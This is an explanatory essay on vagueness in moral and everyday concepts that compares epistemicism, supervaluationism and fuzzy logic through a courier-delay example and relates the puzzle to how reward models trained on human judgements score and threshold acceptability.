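# Vague categories and unknown boundaries in moral concepts and reward models

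## What separates an unknown boundary from a missing one?

In the philosophy of language, a word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall", "heap", "old" and "acceptable" are vague. Philosophers disagree about whether such words have exact boundaries that nobody can know or no exact boundaries at all. The dispute is relevant to machine learning because developers train AI systems on human judgements about what is acceptable or harmful, and the training turns those judgements into numbers.

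A clerk in a delivery office, without a scale, wonders whether a parcel weighs more than 2 kg. A dispatcher wonders whether a courier's 20-minute delay was acceptable. Both might put the chances at about even. Weighing the parcel would settle the clerk's question, but it is much harder to say what would settle the dispatcher's, since the dispatcher already knows the delay to the second. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives a similar pair of sentences about Mary's siblings. Counting them settles whether she has 11, but it can still leave unclear whether she has "many".

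The clerk knows where the boundary is and lacks only the weight. A small change to the dispatcher's case gives an unknown boundary. Suppose the customer's contract sets a maximum delay and the dispatcher has never read it. "Within the contract's limit" then has a cut-off, an exact point on a scale that separates what a term covers from what it doesn't, and he could find it by reading the contract. If there is no contract, there may be no cut-off to find. If there were none, whether the delay was acceptable would be indeterminate, meaning that no fact, known or unknown, would settle it.

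### Borderline cases and inquiry

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases from absolute ones. A relative borderline case is unclear only by a particular method. For instance, people may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can then calculate his body mass index. That test also has unclear cases, for which she might use another test. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle whether he is obese. People sometimes find better methods. Murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

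The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had absolute borderline cases in mind when he defined "vague" for a dictionary in 1902. On his definition, a proposition is vague if for some possible situations it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker would have taken the proposition to allow them or to rule them out. The uncertainty exists "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the listener is ignorant. The dispatcher has called many delays acceptable over the years, and perhaps nothing in that history settles whether the word applies to a delay of 20 minutes.

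We can give up on a question too early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the snake down from its rib cage, though the question sounds unanswerable. Even if we never find a boundary, it doesn't follow that there isn't one. Epistemicists, who hold that vague words have exact cut-offs that we cannot know, can agree that no inquiry will ever settle the 20-minute case and still think it has an answer. So inquiry can show that a boundary exists by finding it, but we can't tell from a failed search whether the boundary is unknown or missing.

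### The sorites paradox

Much of the reason for thinking that vague words lack boundaries comes from the sorites paradox, an argument in which many steps, each too small to matter, carry a word from a clear case to a clear non-case. The name comes from the Greek for "heap", and historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the 4th century BC. For the courier it runs as follows:

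- A delay of 10 minutes is acceptable.
- If a delay of some number of seconds is acceptable, then a delay one second longer is acceptable too.
- Therefore a delay of 31 minutes is acceptable.

The argument reaches its conclusion in 1,260 one-second steps. Its starting point seems true and its conclusion seems false, yet the reasoning between them only repeats one simple inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an argument of this kind needs a series of cases ordered on a scale that determines whether a word applies, very slight differences between neighbouring cases, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. The middle premise relies on what philosophers call "tolerance", meaning that a vague word seems to still apply after any tiny change.

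The obvious response is to reject the middle premise, but in classical logic that means accepting that some particular second turns an acceptable delay into an unacceptable one. Most people find that very hard to believe.

The parcel raises no similar puzzle. "Adding one gram never takes a parcel over 2 kg" is false because it fails at exactly 2,000 grams, and the clerk isn't tempted to believe it even though she doesn't know the parcel's weight. This contrast is some evidence that the dispatcher's difficulty is more than ordinary ignorance. It isn't conclusive, since an epistemicist can reply that every second has a small chance of being the decisive one and that people wrongly round that chance down to zero.

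### Ambiguity, generality and context

Several other features of language can leave a listener unsure even when there is no borderline case. "Bat" is ambiguous, because it can mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning she had in mind. But she can't make a vague word like "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, and if she lays that down as a rule, she has replaced the ordinary word with a more exact one. Égré argues that vagueness is a form of ambiguity because a vague word has many possible precise readings. But neighbouring readings of "tall" differ only slightly ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), while the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated.

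Generality is different again. Someone who says she will visit one of her sisters doesn't specify which one, but the meaning of her words is perfectly clear, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) explains. The same entry's example of context-dependence is "I am hungry", which is about whoever says it.

"Acceptable" also depends on context. A twenty-minute delay matters more for hot soup than for a wardrobe. Fixing the context helps, but it doesn't remove the vagueness. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases, and so does "acceptable for this customer, this parcel and this afternoon".

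### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. Credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1. And when new evidence comes in, a person should drop the possibilities it rules out to zero and scale up the others by a common factor. Bayes' rule puts the second norm into a formula, where H is a hypothesis and E the evidence:

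P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Say the clerk starts with a credence of 0.3 that the parcel is over 2 kg. A colleague lifts it and calls it heavy, which he would do with probability 0.8 if it were over the limit and 0.2 if it were not. Her credence should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

Credences also guide action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility", meaning the average value of an act's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a standard label costs €5, with a €12 surcharge if the parcel is overweight, and a heavy-parcel label costs €9. Before her colleague speaks, the clerk expects the standard label to cost €8.60, so she should buy it. Afterwards she expects it to cost about €12.58, so she should buy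 the heavy-parcel label. This reasoning assumes that the parcel really is on one side of the line or the other. It is much less obvious whether the dispatcher may reason in the same way about "acceptable".

### Reward models

A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to score outputs or outcomes. Developers then use the scores to train another system or to choose among its answers. The method belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose origins Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The human judgements are often comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one, and a reward model trained on comparisons is also known as a preference model. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only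 on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding 100 to every score would not change these probabilities. The scores therefore rank answers without marking where they become good enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point when it calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

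A category like "acceptable" has to come from some other kind of judgement, such as asking raters directly whether something is acceptable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests acceptable-or-unacceptable verdicts for routine content, where finer scales mostly capture noise. It also warns that raters who share the same values may still understand "helpful" or "harmless" differently.

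Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject every answer on offer. They set the score of rejection at zero, so an answer's score is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks it over rejection. An answer above zero counts as acceptable, and the standard behind that zero can vary from prompt to prompt. They added the option to reject because a system that picks the best of many answers may only be picking the least bad. In their experiments, a version tuned for reliability made 70% fewer such mistakes than the ordinary method. The exact cut-off at zero comes from the model's design, and the raters' word "acceptable" may not have an exact cut-off.

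### One number for a 20-minute delay

The courier's case becomes easier to reason about with some figures attached. Let a delay be clearly acceptable up to 10 minutes and clearly unacceptable above 30, and let the candidate cut-offs be spread evenly between those two points. A candidate counts a delay as acceptable if the delay is no longer than the candidate. For a delay of d minutes, with d between 10 and 30, the share of candidates that count it as acceptable is

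(30 − d) / 20

A delay of 15 minutes gets 0.75, one of 20 minutes gets 0.5, and one of 25 minutes gets 0.25.

The courier example simplifies in three ways. Acceptability depends on more than lateness, since a punctual courier can still drop the parcel. The points at 10 and 30 minutes are probably too exact, because it is normally unclear where the unclear cases start. The example also assumes that thresholds are spread evenly between those points. Égré instead draws the thresholds for "tall" from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, which produces an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line.

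The larger difficulty is what the 0.5 is a measure of.

The 0.5 could be a credence. On this reading, there is a hidden cut-off somewhere between 10 and 30 minutes, and the dispatcher, who has no idea where it lies, spreads his belief evenly over the range. Each minute then has a 1 in 20 chance of containing the cut-off. The 0.5 describes his state of mind, and information can change it. If he found a contract with an 18-minute limit, his credence that the 20-minute delay was within the limit would fall to 0.

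Alternatively, there may be no hidden cut-off, and the meaning of "acceptable" may allow anyone who needs an exact rule to draw the line anywhere between 10 and 30 minutes. Each permissible way of making a vague word exact is called a precisification, and half of the precisifications here count 20 minutes as acceptable. The dispatcher could know this share exactly and have nothing left to discover. The share also need not measure how true it is that 20 minutes is acceptable. Under supervaluation, a statement is determinately true only when it is true on every precisification, so neither a share of 0.5 nor one of 0.95 is enough.

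Some philosophers and logicians would attach the number to the statement itself, as a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true) that does not depend on anyone's confidence in it. "A 20-minute delay is acceptable" would then be half true, and the dispatcher could be completely certain of that. Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth where other models use probabilities.

The 0.5 might also come from a survey in which 50 out of 100 customers said that 20 minutes was acceptable. In 1907, the French mathematician Émile Borel connected vague words with this sort of variation between speakers. He thought that questions about what counts as a heap were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". A share of speakers describes a particular population, so a survey in another city might give 0.3, and both figures could be correct.

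The even spread of cut-offs needs a different defence on each reading. On the credence reading, the dispatcher could appeal to the principle of indifference, a disputed norm that says to spread belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. On the share-of-speakers reading, the spread is an empirical claim that a survey could refute. For precisifications, it is a claim about what the word permits, and for degrees of truth, it is a claim about how quickly the degree of truth falls as the delay grows. It is hard to see what observation would settle either of these last two claims.

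The same number can also fit different readings. Suppose that in one group of 100 customers, 50 are sure that a 20-minute delay is acceptable and 50 are sure that it is not, so nobody has a credence of 0.5. In another group of 100, everyone is torn, but they happen to split evenly when a survey makes them choose. Both tallies are 50 to 50. If the customers had been choosing between accepting and rejecting the delay, a reward model of Rho and Lee's kind that fitted either tally exactly would give the delay a score of zero, which is its cut-off. Actual speakers show both patterns of response. Égré reports that when psychologists asked whether an elevator is a vehicle, people disagreed with one another and were also inconsistent in their own answers.

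## Could vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know?

If the dispatcher's 0.5 is a credence about where the cut-off for "acceptable" lies, there has to be a cut-off. Epistemicists think there is one. The best known are the philosophers Timothy Williamson, who defends the view in *Vagueness* (1994), and Roy Sorensen. *Précis of "Vagueness"* (Williamson 1997) summarises Williamson's thesis that a vague sentence about a borderline case expresses something true or false, and that we cannot know which.

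Suppose a courier's delay becomes unacceptable after exactly 19 minutes 40 seconds, though no contract gives that figure and nobody chose it. The 20-minute delay was then unacceptable by 20 seconds, and the dispatcher could never find that out.

In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, a critical study of both men's arguments, Wright (1994) thinks that epistemicists need to give a reason to believe that such cut-offs exist and explain why nobody can find them.

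### The argument from classical logic

As the sorites paradox showed, in classical logic some particular second must make the difference between an acceptable delay and an unacceptable one. This follows from the law of excluded middle, on which every statement of the form "P or not P" is true, so a delay of any given length is either acceptable or not. We can't work out which second it is from logic alone.

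One way to resist is to say that "a 20-minute delay is acceptable" is neither true nor false. Williamson argues that this leads to a contradiction. He relies on the disquotational principle, by which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and false if and only if snow is not white. For the courier, the argument goes:

- Suppose "a 20-minute delay is acceptable" is neither true nor false.
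- Since the sentence is not true, a 20-minute delay is not acceptable.
- Since the sentence is not false, it is not the case that a 20-minute delay is not acceptable.
- The last two steps contradict each other.

Williamson concludes that every borderline statement is either true or false, a principle that logicians call bivalence.

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, sets out a related argument that doesn't mention sentences at all, and calls it "Williamson's puzzle". His example is whether a man called Joe is rich, but it works as well for the courier:

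1. The delay is acceptable or it is not acceptable.
2. If it is acceptable, then it is a determinate fact that it is. If it is not acceptable, then it is a determinate fact that it is not.
3. So there is a determinate fact about whether the delay is acceptable.

The same steps work for any question, so they would also show that there is an objective fact about whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee. Field can't believe this conclusion and looks for the mistake. We could give up excluded middle for vague words, or keep it and reject step 2, so that "it is a determinate fact that the delay is acceptable" says more than "the delay is acceptable". He admits that the second option is hard to make clear. If "determinate" just means "something we could find out", the epistemicist can agree with everything he says.

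Wright objects that the disquotational argument only works against someone who thinks borderline statements are neither true nor false. He thinks of a borderline case as one we have left open, so either verdict is still permissible. Suppose a hiring committee decides that Jones will get an interview and that nobody without a PhD will, and then adjourns. This leaves Dr Smith's case open, and it would be strange to deduce from the laws of logic that the committee has already turned her down. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'The Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, also find fault with the logic of Williamson's argument.

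Sorensen argues for exact cut-offs in a different way, using two clones who start out short and grow at exactly the same rate, with clone A starting slightly before clone B. It seems that A must finish becoming tall before B does. If so, there is a moment when A is tall and B is not, however small the difference in their heights, and "tall" must have an exact threshold. Wright replies that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the finish is at least as exact as the start. "Has grown taller" is about as exact as a phrase can be, but "is tall" is not, and treating it as equally exact would assume the conclusion.

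Williamson thinks that classical logic and the standard account of truth are "vastly superior to the alternatives in simplicity, power, past success", and that this would justify epistemicism even without arguments like these. Anyone who agrees has a reason to accept hidden cut-offs, but the strength of that reason depends on how much logic the rival accounts actually have to give up.

### Why nobody could find the cut-off

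Ignorance of an exact boundary can look like vagueness. Wright (2019), in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, describes a line of soldiers whose heights run from 6 feet 6 inches down to 5 feet 6. People judge by eye which soldiers are under 5 feet 10. One soldier must be the first under that height, but the judges will be confident only towards the ends of the line, and in the middle they will hesitate and contradict one another. So hesitation and disagreement about "acceptable" don't show that it has no cut-off.

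A tape measure would settle the question about the soldiers. The dispatcher already knows the delay to the second, so he must be missing something other than a measurement, which on Williamson's account is exact knowledge of what "acceptable" means.

The meaning of a word depends on how people use it. If customers and couriers had used "acceptable" slightly differently over the years, the cut-off might have been 19 minutes 30 seconds, and nobody would have noticed. Philosophers call this sensitivity semantic plasticity. Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, argues that semantic plasticity is plausible whether or not epistemicism is true. Large changes in use clearly change what words mean, and a large change is made up of many tiny ones.

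Suppose the dispatcher says that a delay of 19 minutes 35 seconds is acceptable. The cut-off is 19 minutes 40 seconds, so he is right. But he would have said the same thing, just as confidently, if the cut-off had been 19 minutes 30 seconds, and then he would have been wrong. Williamson holds that someone who could so easily have been wrong doesn't know, even if he is right. The dispatcher does know that a 2-minute delay is acceptable, because no slight change in how people use the word would have put the cut-off that low.

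Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* gives the example of a man, Jack, whose scalp stays exactly as it is while "bald" comes to have a slightly more demanding standard, so that "Jack is bald" could go from true to false. Most discussions of knowledge consider only how the facts might have been different, but that isn't enough here. It is unclear whether 17 is a small number, yet 17 could not have been any smaller than it is. If we could easily be mistaken about this, it must be because "small" could have meant something different.

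The requirement that knowledge leave room for error also gives a short proof that nobody could know where the cut-off is. Let A(n) mean that a delay of n seconds is acceptable. The margin-for-error principle is then:

if the dispatcher knows that A(n), then A(n + 1) is true

The cut-off of 19 minutes 40 seconds is 1,180 seconds. To know this cut-off, the dispatcher would have to know both that A(1,180) is true and that A(1,181) is false. By the principle, if he knows that A(1,180) is true, then A(1,181) is also true. But people can only know what is so, so A(1,181) would have to be false for him to know that it is false. He therefore can't know both.

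The principle doesn't restart the sorites paradox, because the next step would require the dispatcher to know A(1,181), which could be true without his knowing it. The principle may also help explain why the paradox is so convincing. On this account, "If we know that a delay is acceptable, then a delay one second longer is acceptable too" is true, but people easily confuse it with the same sentence without "we know that", which is false.

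Williamson also says his explanation predicts vagueness about where the borderline cases begin. This makes sense, since the dispatcher doesn't know exactly how far his own knowledge extends.

In the courier example, however, everything between 10 and 30 minutes is unclear. Slight differences in use could explain that whole range only if they could move the cut-off by about ten minutes either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson compares the unpredictability of such thresholds to that of long-term weather. If meaning is as sensitive as the weather, small changes in use could have large effects.

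Wright points out in the 2021 version of *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* that even if the explanation works, it shows at most that we can't locate a cut-off if there is one, not that there is one. In his earlier paper, he also questions whether it explains enough. On Williamson's view, the cut-off doesn't fall between 17 minutes and 17 minutes 1 second, but the dispatcher can't know that either. The short proof doesn't cover this case, because both delays are acceptable and no contradiction follows from his knowing that the cut-off isn't there. The point about shifting meanings seems to help here, since slightly different use of the word might have put the cut-off at that second.

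Wright's objection about justification is harder to answer. He says we have no idea what would justify even a tentative belief about the cut-off, as well as lacking knowledge of it. A margin for error explains why a true belief falls short of knowledge, but a belief can be justified without being true, so the proof doesn't extend to justification.

Wright's other example is a row of garden canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. Nobody can tell by eye which cane is the last one under six feet, and a margin for error explains why. But anyone can find out by measuring. So Williamson has at most explained why we can't find the cut-off for "acceptable" by applying the word in our usual way. If some other method might work, epistemicists should be able to say something about it. If no method could, they still have to explain why we can't discover which exact property the word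 stands for.

In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) grant for most of the paper that vague words have exact cut-offs, but they still find Williamson's explanation of our ignorance unsatisfactory. Sorensen instead explains it by saying that nothing makes a borderline statement true or false, so an investigator has nothing to find. This would explain why every method fails, but it requires accepting that some statements are true even though nothing makes them true.

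### What could select one second?

If the cut-off is at 19 minutes 40 seconds, something must have set it there, even if we could never find it. Wright thinks explaining what sets such cut-offs is the deepest problem for epistemicism. He asks what about our use of "tall" could place its lower threshold at exactly 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches. It is just as hard to see how anything people have said about late deliveries could set the cut-off at 19 minutes 40 seconds rather than one second later.

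One answer is that meaning depends on more than what speakers decide. If one boundary is more natural than its neighbours, a word may have that boundary even though nobody chose it. This is plausible for "water", which refers to a substance with its own chemical structure, but no particular second of a courier's delay marks a similar natural boundary.

Williamson also suggests that a statement is false by default if nothing has made it true. He imagines a new word, "dommal", which is stipulated to apply to all dogs and to nothing that isn't a mammal. He says a cat isn't a dommal, because nobody has done anything to make it one. In the courier's case, this default would make a delay unacceptable whenever our use of "acceptable" doesn't do enough to make the word apply. But we could equally start with "unacceptable" and ask whether our use of that word has done enough to make it apply. When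 use settles neither word, the default gives opposite answers depending on which one we start with.

Domosławski has a better reply, at least against supervaluationists. They say that the way people use a vague word is too coarse to pick out one cut-off and instead permits a range of precisifications, or ways of making the word exact. But then use has to separate the permissible precisifications from all the others, and it is no easier to see how it could do that exactly. If this is a problem for epistemicists, supervaluationists have it too, although pointing that out doesn't solve it.

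The comparison with the weather also fails here, because meteorologists understand the physics that will produce a storm even though they can't predict it a year ahead. Epistemicists don't claim to know the laws by which a community's use of a word determines its cut-off, and Wright complains that they can't even say what such laws would be like.

Wright supports this objection with words that we use to be inexact on purpose. Someone who asks a friend to stand "roughly here" wants to leave some leeway. On the epistemicist view, her request has limits that are exact to the millimetre, and she has no idea what they are. Epistemicists can reply that people often mean more than they know, as when someone wants a glass of water without knowing its chemical composition. But Wright thinks that we use "water" intending to leave its exact nature for chemists to discover, whereas nobody who says "roughly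 here" expects anyone to discover where "here" ends.

### Unknown facts and missing facts

Field's main objection is that epistemicism blurs the difference between facts we cannot check and questions that have no factual answer. Epistemicists sometimes accuse their opponents of verificationism, the view that a question nobody could ever answer isn't a factual question. Field thinks epistemicists make the opposite mistake by treating questions with no factual answer as questions whose answers nobody can know.

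Field argues that scientists need to distinguish facts that nobody can know from cases where there is no fact at all. The physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that nobody could check whether two distant events happened at the same time in an absolute sense, rather than relative to a particular observer. They still had a real disagreement, because Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein thought there wasn't. Our theories also imply that we could never discover some details of the inside of a black hole, but nearly everyone would still call them facts. Field finds it "beyond belief" that the question of whether Joe is rich is anything like that.

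Field has heard epistemicists reply that only the laws of physics stop us from learning about the black hole, whereas it is conceptually impossible to settle a borderline case. Field answers that if "borderline" means that nobody can know, then we can't know whether Joe is rich if he is a borderline case, but in that sense we can't know about the black hole either. To mark a real difference, epistemicists would have to say that it is conceptually impossible to know whether a man with exactly Joe's finances is rich. Someone who thinks there is no fact about whether Joe is rich could say this. Epistemicists think there is a fact that we have no means of detecting, so Field says that on their view our ignorance can only be "a medical limitation on our part".

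Williamson's account of meaning suggests a better reply: the epistemicist can distinguish the two cases by the source of the ignorance. A physicist who understood every word in her question perfectly would still not know what was inside the black hole. The dispatcher knows all the ordinary facts about the delay, and his ignorance comes from how easily the meaning of "acceptable" could have been different. Magidor (2019), in *Epistemicism and the Sorites Paradox*, lists the need for such a distinction among the four main challenges to epistemicism. This reply won't satisfy Field, who wants to say that one question has an answer and the other doesn't.

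### Does ignorance explain why inquiry seems pointless?

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, observes that we don't want to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and that this reluctance feels quite unlike our reluctance to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. It is natural to think that even somebody who knew all the relevant facts about the glass would decline to answer.

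An epistemicist can explain why nobody investigates where a vague word's exact boundary lies: there is no point in looking for what we can't find. But people do wonder about things they will never discover, such as what Julius Caesar had for breakfast on a particular day, while wondering about the exact second at which a delay stops being acceptable seems silly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who dreads growing old. Field denies that the man could rationally fear that he has *just* passed the threshold of old age.

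In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson thinks people resist the epistemic view because they assume that all truths are within reach of someone who knows the truths of natural science. If we already know how many grains there are and how they are arranged, we expect to be able to tell whether they make a heap. When we can't, we conclude that there is nothing more to know. Williamson rejects the assumption, and he may be right to. But rejecting it shows only that there could be a further fact about the heap, and doesn't make it any more natural to wonder what that fact is.

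Another argument is that we must already give the exact thresholds some credence, whatever we feel about them. Suppose a man bets, for each day of his life, that he did not become old on that day. If he wins every bet, he did not become old on any day. So if he is old now, he must have lost one, and the bookmaker can demand payment without saying which. To avoid a guaranteed loss, he should give every day a small probability of being the day he became old. The argument works well if there was such a day. Someone who thinks there wasn't can reply that nobody would have a right to collect.

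### What this offers a Bayesian

For a Bayesian, the attraction of epistemicism is that the dispatcher's credence has something to be about. The cut-off is a real quantity, like the weight of the clerk's parcel, and his credences about it obey the ordinary rules of probability for the same reason that hers do. If the cut-off is in fact 19 minutes 40 seconds, his 0.5 is a credence in something false, which can happen to any reasonable person. (Field rejects this picture and develops a different theory of credence for such cases.)

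The dispatcher still can't learn what the cut-off is. Bayes' rule lets him compare two hypotheses about it when he gets some new evidence E:

new odds of 19:40 against 19:41 = old odds × P(E given 19:40) / P(E given 19:41)

To favour one hypothesis, he needs evidence that would be more likely if it were true. For the contract, he could read the document. For the word "acceptable", it is hard to think of anything he might observe that would be more likely with a cut-off at 19 minutes 40 seconds than with one a second later, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the odds don't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the day on which a child stops being a child. Even imaginative Bayesians can't describe a situation in which a single day would make a more noticeable difference.

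Learning more about how people talk might help him a little. If nearly every customer called a 28-minute delay unacceptable, he could reasonably think a cut-off above 28 minutes less likely. But even with a record of every use of the word, he would still need to know how usage determines the cut-off, and epistemicists can't tell him that.

The dispatcher's credences also can't be checked, because he never finds out whether he judged a borderline delay correctly. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain, by contrast, finds out the next day whether it rained, and over many days she can see how good her forecasts are.

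## How can a word be meaningful without an exact boundary?

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, invents a word, "nice", that applies to numbers. Any number above 15 is nice, and any number below 13 is not. That is the whole definition, so it doesn't cover 13, 14 or 15. Someone who has learned it knows everything about the word's meaning and can use it correctly for nearly every number, but she couldn't find out whether 14 is nice by studying the word further. Fine thinks ordinary vague words are also incomplete in this way, with no further meaning to discover.

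If "acceptable" works this way, there is no cut-off for the dispatcher to discover. The way people use the word settles that a 5-minute delay is acceptable and a 40-minute delay isn't, but leaves 20 minutes undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we can leave a meaning open on purpose and fill it in later, when we know more about what we need.

The difficulty is reasoning with such a word. If "a 20-minute delay is acceptable" is neither true nor false, we need some way to tell which longer statements containing it are true.

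### Truth on every precisification

Fine shows why vagueness can't be handled in the simplest way, by adding a third truth value, "indefinite", and working out the value of a longer sentence from the values of its parts. A coloured blob might be on the border between pink and red and also be a borderline case of "small". Then "the blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because pink and red exclude each other, whereas "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", so a rule that considers only the values of the parts can't give them different values.

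Fine calls the logical links between borderline statements "penumbral connections", after the penumbra, or half-shadow, in which borderline cases lie. One such link in the courier example is that if a delay of 22 minutes is acceptable, a delay of 18 minutes must be too, even though both may be borderline cases.

Fine explains that we could make our words more exact in a way that made the blob clearly pink and clearly small, but not in a way that made it clearly pink and clearly red. He therefore bases truth on precisifications, which are ways of making vague words exact. On each precisification, every sentence is true or false by the ordinary rules of logic. A sentence is true overall if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

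In the sentence "a 20-minute delay is acceptable or it is not", the first half is true if the cut-off is 25 minutes, and the second half is true if it is 15 minutes. The whole sentence is true on every cut-off, so supervaluationists count it as true, although neither half is true on every cut-off. They can therefore keep the law of excluded middle without accepting that every statement is true or false.

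Fine compares vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whichever kind of bank we mean, but "John went to the bank" is true on only one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to treating vagueness like this: a sentence that would be true however we cleared it up isn't necessarily true as it stands. Fine does distinguish the two, comparing an ambiguous sentence to several finished pictures on top of one another and a vague one to a single unfinished picture "with marginal notes for completion". The notes include the penumbral connections, so they already rule out some ways of finishing the picture.

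Under supervaluationism, the sorites paradox has a false premise. "If a delay is acceptable, a delay one second longer is acceptable too" is false on every precisification, because each one has a last acceptable second. Williamson's broadest argument for hidden cut-offs was that the alternatives give up too much classical logic, but supervaluationists keep all of it for sentences like these.

### The "determinately" operator

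Fine adds an operator to the language so that we can say within it that a 20-minute delay is a borderline case. He reads the operator as "definitely", while other philosophers read it as "determinately". "Determinately P" is true when P is true on every precisification. A delay is a borderline case of "acceptable" when it is neither determinately acceptable nor determinately not acceptable.

One reply to the argument for a determinate fact keeps excluded middle but rejects "if the delay is acceptable, then it is determinately acceptable". Field found this reply hard to spell out in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, but the "determinately" operator gives it a clear sense. With a cut-off at 25 minutes, a 20-minute delay is acceptable, but it isn't determinately acceptable, because a cut-off at 15 minutes is also permissible. The "if" sentence is therefore false on the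 25-minute precisification, so it isn't true overall and the argument fails.

Epistemicists can use the same formal apparatus, though. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, point out that an epistemicist can also accept a range of precisifications while thinking that only one of them is correct. The logic alone can't show that this view is wrong.

Adding "determinately" also means giving up some familiar rules of inference. If P is true, it is true on every precisification, so we can infer "determinately P" from P. Normally, when we can infer Q from P, we can also assert "if P, then Q". Here we can't, as the 20-minute delay showed. We also can't infer "the delay is not acceptable" from "the delay is not determinately acceptable". If we could, we could show in the same way that the delay is not *un*acceptable, and the two conclusions would contradict each other.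 Supervaluationists can reply that these rules fail only for arguments that contain the new operator.

They also have to answer Williamson's argument from the disquotational principle. If truth is truth on every precisification, this principle and excluded middle imply that one half of "the delay is acceptable or it is not" is true. Fine distinguishes two notions of truth. The first obeys the disquotational principle and is exactly as vague as the sentence it describes. The second, which is the ordinary notion, is stronger, and applies only when the sentence is determinately true in the first sense. Anyone who thinks disquotation is simply what "true" means will find this distinction hard to accept.

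### Degrees of truth in fuzzy logic

An 11-minute delay is surely much closer to being clearly acceptable than a 29-minute delay, but Fine treats both as borderline, so calling either one acceptable is neither true nor false. Fuzzy logic represents the difference with degrees of truth. On the courier's scale, "an 11-minute delay is acceptable" is true to degree 0.95 and "a 29-minute delay is acceptable" to degree 0.05, and no single second changes the degree by more than a tiny amount.

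The most common rules for longer sentences are:

- not A = 1 − A
- A and B = the smaller of the two degrees
- A or B = the larger of the two degrees

In the sentence "22 minutes is acceptable and 18 is not", the first half has degree 0.4. "18 minutes is acceptable" has degree 0.6, so the second half also has degree 0.4. A sentence joined by "and" takes the smaller degree of its two halves, so this one has degree 0.4 and is nearly half true. But no cut-off makes it true, because a longer delay can't be acceptable when a shorter one isn't. A dispatcher who said it to a customer would sound confused.

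This is the same problem as Fine's pink and red blob, and using more than three values doesn't solve it. Iacona and Iaquinto repeat an example of Williamson's about a man drifting off to sleep. At some point "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are equally true, and then "he is awake and he is asleep" is as true as either. Likewise, taking the larger degree for "or" doesn't explain why we can safely say that a man is tall or of average height when we can't safely say either one alone.

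Some degree theorists, including the philosopher Nicholas Smith, accept these results. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, reviews Smith's book-length defence. Smith counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least 0.5 true whenever its premises are more than 0.5 true. A contradiction is never more than 0.5 true and excluded middle is never less, so Smith recovers the classical rules of inference in a standard language. Williams doubts that this is enough. By the usual standards of logic, we should reject contradictions outright, but Smith thinks that belief should match expected truth value, so we should be half confident in a contradiction that we know is half true.

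Some evidence supports Smith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments suggest that people are as willing to say a borderline case is both one thing and the other as to say it is neither. So "20 minutes is acceptable and it isn't" may not sound so bad. It is harder to imagine anyone half agreeing that 22 minutes is acceptable and 18 is not.

Fuzzy logic also makes it hard to tell which arguments to trust. Under a common rule for "if", a conditional falls short of complete truth only by as much as its second part is less true than its first. "If a 14-minute delay is acceptable, a 15-minute delay is too" is then 0.95 true. The general claim that an extra minute never matters is also 0.95 true, because a general claim is as true as its least true instance. This explains nicely why the sorites premise seems true. But the sorites argument now has one completely true premise,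 one premise that is 0.95 true, and a completely false conclusion.

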